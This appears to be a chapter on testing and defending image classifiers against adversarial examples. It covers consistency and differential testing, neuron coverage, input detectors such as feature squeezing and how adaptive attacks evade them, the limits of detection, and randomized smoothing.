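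Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features each network relies on. They used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Most networks that recognise ostriches need something like the head and legs, so a change that disrupts those should transfer widely. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of example pictures. They did not run an experiment that manipulates the features and measures the effect on transfer.

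The attack budget is another reason for caution, because the attacks were eight times larger than the changes used in training. White-box PGD at only 5/255 had already cut all 36 trained networks to below 13% accuracy, so the targets had little robustness left at 16/255.

Older results at the training budget show the same effect, but a much smaller one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy when attacked with examples from an ordinary copy, and 64.2% with examples from a separately trained robust copy. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with TRADES and Mądry-style networks, which kept 66% to 70% accuracy against attacks from the other robust network and 84% to 88% against attacks from an ordinary one. An attacker who doesn't know the target would therefore do better to compute the attack on a downloaded robust network. Within its training budget, Mądry's CIFAR-10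 network still withstood these transferred attacks much better than a direct white-box attack, which reduced its accuracy to 45.8%.

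## How can consistency tests find failures before a network is used?

Adversarial training needs the correct label for every picture it attacks, and it usually covers only small changes. Many practical failures fall outside those limits. For example, fog alters a road picture heavily, and nobody has recorded the correct steering angle for most foggy roads.

Software testers face a similar problem when they don't know what a program should output. They can instead check a relation between several outputs, called a metamorphic relation. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sum of 3,817 and 2,946 can still check that an addition program gives the same result when the numbers are swapped. Similarly, a driving network should give about the same steering angle for a slightly darker picture of the same road. If the two angles differ widely, at least one is wrong, although the tester may not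 know which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write the general rule as

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

Here $P$ is a relation that people can verify between inputs, $f$ is the network, and $Q$ is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy whenever $P$ holds. The search for adversarial examples is a special case, where $P$ means "these pictures differ by at most ε" and $Q$ means "these labels are the same". Developers can also use such checks to screen incoming inputs or train networks to satisfy them, but the tests below are for finding faults in finished networks.

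### One test, from relation to reported failure

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built a tool for testing networks that steer a car from camera pictures. They tried it on three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition. Each network outputs a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means the wheel is turned 25 degrees.

A car can safely steer at slightly different angles on the same road, so the relation needs some tolerance. Tian and colleagues used

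$$(\hat{\theta} - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the human driver's angle for the original picture, $\theta_t$ is the network's angle for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. The tester chooses λ.

One of the networks, Chauffeur, had an MSE of 0.06, so the limit is 0.30 when λ is 5. Suppose a tester adds artificial rain to a picture of a straight road where the driver's angle was 0. If the network outputs 0.7, which is 17.5 degrees, the squared deviation is 0.49, so DeepTest reports a failure. A person can look at the picture and confirm that the car should still drive straight. However, an output of 0.5 would pass because its square is 0.25, even though it would turn the wheel 12.5 degrees on a straight road.

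The number of reported failures depends heavily on this tolerance. For simple alterations such as blurring and changes in brightness, Tian and colleagues counted 23,391 failures at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. The limit also rises with the network's error, so a less accurate network gets an easier test.

At λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. One network accounted for 4,112 of the fog failures, so the total probably reflects a few weaknesses that showed up many times. Tian and colleagues checked the reports by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms.

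They also had to exclude alterations that change the right answer, such as a large rotation. Of the simple alterations, they kept only those that left the network's average error close to its original level. This removes many false alarms, but it also discards any alteration that confuses the network on most pictures, which may be the most serious kind of failure.

To see if the failures could be repaired, Tian and colleagues retrained one network on about two thirds of a set of foggy and rainy pictures and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The test pictures had the same artificial fog and rain as the training pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would make smaller errors in real weather.

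### Comparing several networks

Differential testing runs several systems built for the same job and looks for inputs on which they disagree. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied it to neural networks. Their tool starts with an input that all the networks put in the same class $c$, picks one network $j$ at random, and changes the input step by step to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

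$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. Increasing the sum keeps the other networks at their original answer, while the second term pushes network $j$ away from it. In the last term, $f_n(x)$ is the output of a unit inside the network that earlier tests have not activated. The two λs weight these terms. Like PGD, the tool follows a gradient with respect to the input, but needs no correct label.

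The tool can also limit the search to realistic changes. It can make a whole image lighter or darker, cover a rectangular part of it, or add small black spots that resemble dirt on a lens. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left but turned right into the guardrail when the same image was slightly darker.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, photographs (ImageNet), driving pictures, PDF files and Android apps. For each network, they started from 2,000 inputs and found between 789 and 2,000 that caused disagreement. They found more than 1,960 for each of the three ImageNet classifiers.

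When networks disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Pei and colleagues suggest using the majority answer as the label for retraining. In digit recognition, retraining with DeepXplore's inputs improved accuracy by one to three percentage points more than retraining with random or adversarial inputs.

Differential testing can't find a mistake that all the compared networks share. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. The earlier results on transfer attacks make this doubtful, because different networks often gave the same wrong answer to an adversarial example. So agreement between networks is weaker evidence that they are correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

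### Does neuron coverage measure how thorough a test is?

Both tools try to increase neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs covered all the code for every network they checked, but at most 34% of the units.

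Later work found little connection between neuron coverage and robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares coverage with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how large a change is needed to fool a network. The correlations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks whose test sets had higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust.

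That comparison doesn't directly test whether coverage helps testers find useful failures. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested this more directly in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They used DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool that alters pictures, to find failures, then retrained networks on them. Failures that increased coverage were no more useful for retraining than failures that didn't, with no significant difference on any of 11 quality measures. FGSM and PGD also found significantly more failures than DeepHunter. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes a similar result by Harel-Canada and colleagues, in which taking coverage into account reduced the number of failures found.

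The best defence of neuron coverage is that it was meant to make tests more varied, not to predict robustness. In three runs on MNIST, Pei and colleagues found that including coverage in the search moved the pictures 7% to 30% further from their starting points in ℓ1 distance. It also reduced the number of disagreements found, for example from 871 to 776 in the first run. A larger change to a picture doesn't necessarily reveal a different fault, so the larger changes are weak evidence that coverage makes tests more thorough.

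Coverage-guided tools can still be useful because they seem to find different weaknesses than gradient attacks do, so a developer has reason to use both. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training with gradient attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and even lowered accuracy on those pictures. Retraining on DeepHunter's pictures didn't repair the failures found by gradient attacks either. DeepHunter rotates and blurs pictures while gradient attacks only adjust pixel values, but these differences don't seem to fully explain the results, because the failures remained when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to changes in contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels.

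### When people can't grade the answers

Consistency checks are especially useful when nobody knows the correct answer. Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where the best programs play far better than people. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same.

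In this test on 200,000 random positions, the program's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Another test checked whether the rating stayed the same after the program played its own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, its estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0%. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

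The same study tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions about future events. Fluri and colleagues scored violations of each check from 0 to 1 and counted a score above 0.2 as a strong violation. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 65% chance, the score is 0.25, because the two add up to 125% instead of 100%.

| Check | What consistent forecasts must satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
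|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Some quantities only move one way, such as world-record times | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)P(B) = P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The percentages are the shares of tests with a strong violation. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in a repeat of the paraphrasing test. These results are from 2023, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

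The study also found that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The experiment was small and used only one prompt, but it's a reason not to treat passing one check as evidence of general consistency.

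Consistency tests also found contradictions in bail decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail, then judged versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse, so at least one of the two decisions was unreasonable, even if we don't know which.

### What decision boundaries look like

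A tester who knew the shape of a network's decision boundary would know where to look for failures. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured several properties of this boundary in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. They first asked whether all the inputs that a network puts in one class are connected, or whether adversarial examples lie in separate pockets. In an ImageNet network, they took pairs of inputs with the same predicted class and looked for a path between them that never left that class. Some pairs included an adversarial example, or random noise altered to get that label. They found almost straight paths in all these settings. They checked only finely spaced points along each path, so this is strong evidence of connection but not a proof.

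They then used two small networks to measure how sharply the boundary curves near 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. Many of those few directions were the same for different pictures, and the boundary near new pictures also curved along directions calculated from 100 training pictures.

Fawzi and colleagues selected the 200 most strongly shared directions out of 3,072 and measured the length of the part of a change within them as a percentage of the whole change's length. This was 25% for random noise, about what is expected by chance (√(200/3072) ≈ 0.255), 60% to 64% for adversarial changes, and only about 10% for the difference between two real pictures. Noise within these directions also caused many more errors than equally large noise outside them.

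This suggests one reason ordinary test accuracy reveals so little about fragile regions. Real pictures differ mainly in directions where the network is stable, while attacks make more use of unstable ones. Random testing within the 200 directions should therefore find more failures than random testing across all 3,072, although the measurements come from small networks and may not carry over to larger ones.

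Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region in Deep Neural Network*, looked at smaller regions inside the network's classes. They put two inputs in the same region if both switched on the same units in the network's second-to-last layer. They then divided the number of regions containing at least one training picture by the number of training pictures. A ratio near 1 means almost every picture has a region to itself.

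Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy could have very different ratios. One CIFAR-10 network had a ratio of 0.99, while another, trained with smaller batches, had one of 0.007 and was more robust to PGD. Across 947 networks, a lower ratio usually went with higher robust accuracy. This is only a correlation, and Park and colleagues noted that some failed attacks can involve a zero gradient. Zero gradients are a sign of gradient masking, so some networks with low ratios may be harder to attack without being more robust.

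### How many random tests are enough?

Suppose a fragile region fills 1 in 10,000 of the space being tested. A random input has a 0.9999 chance of missing it, so $n$ independent inputs all miss it with probability $0.9999^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be no more than 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

The tester needs about 30,000 samples. For small regions, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the region's share of the space, so the tester needs about three billion samples for a region that fills one billionth of it.

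A gradient search often takes much less computation than testing random changes. PGD with 20 steps and ten restarts calculates 200 gradients for each picture, and each gradient takes only a few times as much computation as a prediction. The difference can be enormous when there are many inputs. In the earlier example of a linear score, fewer than one in 10¹⁸⁰ random changes would alter the answer, but an attacker could find a change that does with a single gradient.

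Guided search can help even without gradients. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters chess positions and keeps those with the largest contradictions. With Leela at a higher search setting, rating changes above 0.75 appeared in 0.08% to 0.2% of the positions the algorithm tried, compared with 0.01% of random positions. However, the algorithm found fewer small contradictions, with changes above 0.05 in about 9% of its positions and 15% of random ones.

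Random sampling can estimate how common failures are. If 30,000 random tests all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that failures make up less than about 1 in 10,000 of the inputs they sampled from. A gradient search that finds no failures gives no such estimate, and it may have missed some because of gradient masking. For some relations, the tester needs neither method. If only a picture's brightness varies, they can try every brightness level.

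### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A network can pass every consistency check and still be useless. A driving network that always steers straight ahead gives the same answer in sunshine, rain and fog. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation and paraphrasing checks, and it satisfies Bayes' rule because both sides of the equation equal 0.25.

A consistency test that only compares a network's answers with one another will miss an error the network repeats, such as labeling a wolf as a dog in every version of a picture. DeepTest partly avoids this problem by comparing the network's steering angle with a human driver's, but that requires a correct answer for the original picture. Where no correct answers exist, as with forecasts of distant events, a consistency test can prove that the system made a mistake but not that its answers are accurate.

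## Can inconsistent predictions reveal an attacked input?

The tests in the last section look for faults before the network is used, but a similar check can screen inputs during use. The system classifies each incoming picture and one or more altered copies of it, and raises an alarm if the predictions differ by more than a threshold. The idea is that the network still classifies a normal picture of a cat as a cat after slight blurring, whereas an adversarial example depends on precise pixel values, so blurring it often restores the label the picture had before the attack.

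The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both rates.

### Feature squeezing, step by step

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, made the altered copies by removing detail. They reasoned that picture formats allow far more colour values than anyone needs to recognise an object, and that attackers exploit the surplus. Their detector works as follows:

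1. It makes a copy with fewer colours. To keep $i$ bits per value, it multiplies each value (from 0 to 1) by $2^i - 1$, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by $2^i - 1$ again. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1. If an attacker raises a background pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, rounding returns it to 0.
2. It makes a smoothed copy, in which each pixel takes the median value of a small window around it, such as 2×2 pixels. This removes isolated changes that are too large for rounding to undo. For colour pictures, it makes a third copy by averaging similar patches from a wider area.
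3. It classifies the original and every copy, and computes the ℓ1 distance between the original's class probabilities and each copy's. This distance runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, for complete certainty about different classes.
4. It takes the largest distance as the score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the network gives a picture probabilities of 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for truck, and gives the smoothed copy 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The score is 0.80 + 0.77 + 0.03 = 1.60. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so this picture raises an alarm. If the copy had received 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the score would be 0.40, below the threshold.

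Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of unaltered pictures exceeded it, so they needed no adversarial examples to build the detector. The threshold was only 0.0029 on MNIST because squeezing hardly changes a black-and-white digit. It had to be much higher on CIFAR-10, where squeezing can change the model's prediction even for an unaltered picture. Smoothing alone lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 94.84% to 89.29%.

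Xu and colleagues tested the detector with up to eleven attacks per dataset, none of which was designed to evade it. Overall, it caught 98.15% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet, with false-alarm rates of 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33%. On CIFAR-10, it caught every example from several sophisticated attacks but only 20.8% of those from FGSM, the simplest attack in the set. They suspect this is because FGSM makes larger changes, while squeezing works best on small ones.

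### An attacker who knows about the squeezing

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier and even better result for feature squeezing, an accuracy of 99.74% on a test set in which half the inputs were adversarial examples. Those examples came from two simple attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. The paper then tests an adaptive attack, which searches for pictures that the network misclassifies and that produce nearly the same output before and after squeezing.

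They drew 100 test pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and excluded any that the network already misclassified. The attack succeeded on all the others. On CIFAR-10, the attacked pictures had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the unaltered ones, so they looked more normal by the detector's measure. The detector did force the attacker to make larger changes. Their average ℓ2 size rose from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST.

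Xu and colleagues replied that the attack did not limit the size of its changes. They ran it on MNIST against their own version of the detector, with a threshold of 0.0029 instead of He and colleagues' 0.3076. The attack succeeded on 68% of pictures, but on only 1% when they cut every pixel change back to at most 0.3.

The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The attack hadn't been limited to pixel changes of 0.3 during its search, and its largest change averaged 0.79, so cutting the changes back afterwards would naturally spoil most of the attacked images. The test doesn't show how well an attack would do if it stayed within 0.3 from the start. The reply also covers only MNIST, where a very low threshold is possible. On CIFAR-10, the pictures that He and colleagues produced scored far below the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used, although the two teams used somewhat different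 squeezers.

Xu and colleagues also tried varying the rounding cutoff at random. With no limit on the size of the changes to the pictures, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%, then rose to about 46% once the attack accounted for the randomness. Many of the resulting pictures were unrecognisable. Athalye and colleagues say that whenever designers modify a defence, they need to test the new version with an attack designed for it.

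### Dropout and noise

Feinman and colleagues proposed altering the network instead of the picture. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, and developers normally use it only in training. Their detector leaves it on, classifies the same picture many times and measures how much the outputs vary:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \|F_r(x)\|^2 - \left\| \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x) \right\|^2$$

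$F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities in run $r$, $L$ is the number of runs, and the double bars stand for Euclidean length. If every run gives the same output, $U$ is 0. If half the runs give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so $U$ is 0.5.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested this detector in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, using 30 runs per picture. On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of the examples from two simple attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, it caught 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

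The detector caught 60% of the examples from the first adaptive attack. The researchers then worked out why the search was failing and changed its objective, after which 98% of the attacks succeeded. The first result alone would have made the defence look fairly strong.

Evading the dropout test did require larger changes. Their average ℓ2 size on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is almost enough for a person to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which is still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout test the only detector in their study that they had not completely broken.

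Roth and colleagues (2019) instead add random noise to the picture and test whether the class scores shift as they normally would for a picture with the predicted label. The noise may push an adversarial example's scores back towards the correct class. An adaptive attacker can aim to evade the test by making a misclassified picture whose scores shift normally. Unlike this test, a related method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies can sometimes guarantee its answer.

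### Re-tests of many detectors

The dropout detector was one of ten from seven papers that Carlini and Wagner examined. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attack not meant to evade them. One of the six, which uses the outputs of the network's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks, but only 81% from a stronger one, with false alarms on 28% of unaltered pictures. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets.

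Carlini and Wagner found that one detector's apparent statistical difference between normal and adversarial MNIST digits came from the border pixels. These pixels are almost always exactly zero in MNIST, and attacks tend to change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no blank border. An attacker could also avoid detection on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged.

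He et al. combined three detectors from this group and raised an alarm if any of them did. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 change needed to evade all three was still imperceptible, at 0.18 compared with 0.11 for an undefended network. Examples built to evade one detector often evaded another too, at rates from 18% to 96% depending on the pair.

He and colleagues also tested a detector based on agreement between networks, in which one network recognises all ten digits and many specialists each recognise only some. The adaptive attack produced a unanimous wrong answer for every MNIST picture they tried, with changes about 81% larger than those needed to fool a single network. This supports the earlier doubt that agreement between networks is strong evidence that they are right.

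If a designer reports that an adaptive attack failed, they may have chosen a poor attack, as Carlini and Wagner did in their first attempt on the dropout test. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences and concluded that designers' own adaptive tests are typically incomplete.

### Inconsistency between layers

A more recent detector looks for inconsistency inside the network. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of every layer for a clean picture and an altered copy. Attacks often made the difference between the two jump from one layer to the next, usually at only one or two layers, while harmless alterations such as crops, flips and random noise rarely did. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, at least one jump exceeded the normal range in 87.5% of attacked copies and 3.6% of harmless ones.

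In use, the detector has no clean copy to compare with the input, so it relies on two indirect scores. For the first, small additional networks trained on clean pictures reconstruct the earlier layers' outputs from the last layer's output. This score is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. For the second, the detector alters the picture slightly and measures how much the final answer changes relative to the inner layers. It then converts each score to a common scale, based on its rank among scores for clean pictures, and combines the two so that an unusual value of either can raise an alarm.

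Yun and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. On CIFAR-10, against attacks not designed to evade the detector, the combined score had an AUC of 99.99% for AutoAttack and 95.95% for Square Attack alone.

They also ran an adaptive version of PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, designed to fool the classifier and lower the detector's score at the same time. Among pictures the network had classified correctly before the attack, they counted the defence as successful unless the attack did both. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the defence succeeded on 20.7% to 23.4% of these pictures, depending on how the attack was weighted between the two goals. At a 25% false-alarm rate, it succeeded on 44% to 54%, compared with about 19% for two earlier detectors.

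Pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the success rate to over 93% at a 5% false-alarm rate. However, Yun and colleagues tried only a few versions of the attack and say that stronger searches and restarts still need testing.

### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that spotting an attacked picture is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly when computing time is unlimited. He calls a detector robust on a picture at distance ε if it accepts the unaltered picture and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. From such a detector, he builds a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects anything.

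Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 and an attacker has changed a picture $x$ by at most 4/255, giving $\hat{x}$. The new classifier proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all pictures within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that picture.

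The search is certain to succeed because the original picture $x$ lies within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find a different picture, $x'$, but the label will still be correct. $x'$ is at most 4/255 from $\hat{x}$, which is at most 4/255 from $x$, so $x'$ is at most 8/255 from $x$. The detector correctly labels every picture it accepts within that distance of $x$.

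The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, again with unlimited computation.

The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms satisfy it, but the usual measure of a sticker-like patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't. The search in step 2 is also far too slow to run on a real network. However, the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector.

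The theorem is therefore mainly useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr calculated the robust accuracy implied by the results of 14 published detectors, subtracting each one's clean errors, false alarms and missed attacks from 100%. He then compared these figures with the best robust classifiers at half the perturbation budget. For example, Miller and colleagues' detector had an implied robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. If that were right, the detector could be used to build a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30%.

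| Detector | Dataset and budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr thinks it much more likely that these detectors were weaker than they seemed than that their designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, mainly because most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. The noise test of Roth and colleagues is one of the two exceptions, so its claim isn't surprisingly strong, but it could still be wrong.

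Tramèr's classifier is allowed unlimited computation, and such a slow classifier might really be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr doubts this because the evidence he cites suggests that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computation. In later scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues found that more computation also helps, which complicates his argument. But they used the extra computation for training, whereas Tramèr's classifier can use it only when classifying a picture.

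Some of the 14 teams had also claimed less than the comparison assumes. Xu and colleagues, for example, described their detector as effective against attacks that don't adapt to it and left adaptive attacks for further study. The theorem doesn't contradict their results, but it shows how far those results could be from worst-case robustness.

Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

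The newest result looks less extraordinary under the same check. If the adversarially trained classifier that Yun and colleagues used misclassifies 15% of clean pictures, adding 5% for false alarms and about 7% for successful attacks gives an error of at most 27%. The robust accuracy with detection is then at least 73% at 8/255. Tramèr's table lists a classifier with 79% at 4/255, half that perturbation size, so the claim is plausible, but it must be tested with stronger attacks to find out whether it is true.

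### How many alarms are real?

Even a detector that nobody tries to evade can be of little use if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is attacked, and the detector catches 95% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of a million inputs:

- 100 are attacked, and 95 of these raise an alarm.
- 999,900 are normal, and 49,995 of these raise an alarm.

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms (about 0.2%) are real, so someone who checked every alarm would look at more than 500 false ones for each attack they found.

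Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the detector still caught 95% of attacks at that setting, about 0.9% of alarms would be real. But detectors also miss more attacks when the threshold is stricter. When Xu and colleagues lowered their false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, their detection rate fell from 84.53% to 61.88%.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. It is difficult to set a detection threshold that achieves this. Yun and colleagues use a rule that guarantees a chosen false-alarm rate on average, but for a rate this low it needs at least 10,500 clean pictures, more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains. The guarantee also assumes that future pictures resemble those used to set the threshold. When Yun and colleagues made severe but harmless changes to the pictures, the detector raised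 too many alarms until they reset the threshold using pictures changed in the same way.

A high accuracy figure can hide this problem. The 99.74% accuracy for feature squeezing came from a test set that was half adversarial, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero, if every mistake was a missed attack, to 0.52%, if every mistake was a false alarm. With a 0.52% false-alarm rate and 1 attack in 10,000 inputs, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

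### Where detection is still useful

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If 1 input in 10 is attacked, about 68% of the alarms from the detector in the example above are real. A service may see attacks this often from a source it already has reason to suspect.

Detection can also stop attackers who don't know about it. Yun and colleagues tested an attack that used only the classifier's outputs and made up to 1,000 queries per picture. It reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 5.54%, but with the detector in place, the defence succeeded on 97.62% of pictures. The attack did not try to evade the detector, so this result is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

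Failed attempts may expose an attacker who has to try many inputs. On MNIST, feature squeezing raised an alarm for 20% of failed adversarial examples and about 4% of normal pictures. At those rates, 200 normal pictures would cause about 8 alarms, and 200 failed attempts would cause about 40. An operator who counts alarms per user could notice the difference even though most alarms are false, unless the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts.

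False alarms matter less when the response to them causes little disruption. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drone that returns to base when it detects a suspicious input. A photo service could ask the user for another picture, but a car that braked hard on 5% of camera frames would be dangerous.

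## When does agreement under random noise amount to a guarantee?

The detectors in the last section flag a picture when altered copies of it get different predictions. A system can instead use the most common prediction among the copies as the label, so that it still gives an answer when the picture has been attacked. With the right kind of noise and enough copies, this method can mathematically guarantee that no change to the picture below a certain size would alter the label.

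### A vote over nearby points

Attacks that search for the smallest successful change produce images just past the decision boundary, so many nearby points are still on the correct side. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) bases a defence on this. Its classifier draws 1,000 random points from a small box around the input, runs an ordinary network on each and returns the most common label.

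The box lets each pixel move by up to $r$ in either direction. A larger box around an attacked picture extends further back across the boundary, but around an unaltered picture it also includes more points that the network misclassifies. Cao and Gong so chose the largest $r$ that didn't lower accuracy on a set of unaltered pictures. This was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. One strong attack fooled the underlying network every time, but the same pictures fooled the vote 0.2% of the time on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

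That attack was not designed to beat the vote, and when Cao and Gong pushed the changes further in the same direction, the best success rates rose to 64% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, then designed an attack for this defence. It searches for a picture that the network misclassifies along with 19 copies shifted in fixed random directions. In tests on 100 pictures from each dataset, the vote's accuracy fell to 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the changes were only about 37% larger than those needed to fool the undefended network.

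### Randomized smoothing

Cao and Gong had no proof linking the outcome of the vote to the size of the change an attacker needs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a link for Gaussian noise, improving on weaker guarantees from two earlier teams. They start with any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, and define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the label $f$ is most likely to give when noise is added to the input:

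$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η is independent for every input value and has standard deviation σ. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The theorem guarantees that $g$ returns the same label for every input at an ℓ2 distance of less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

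Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The formula also works with a lower bound on $p_A$ and an upper bound on $p_B$.

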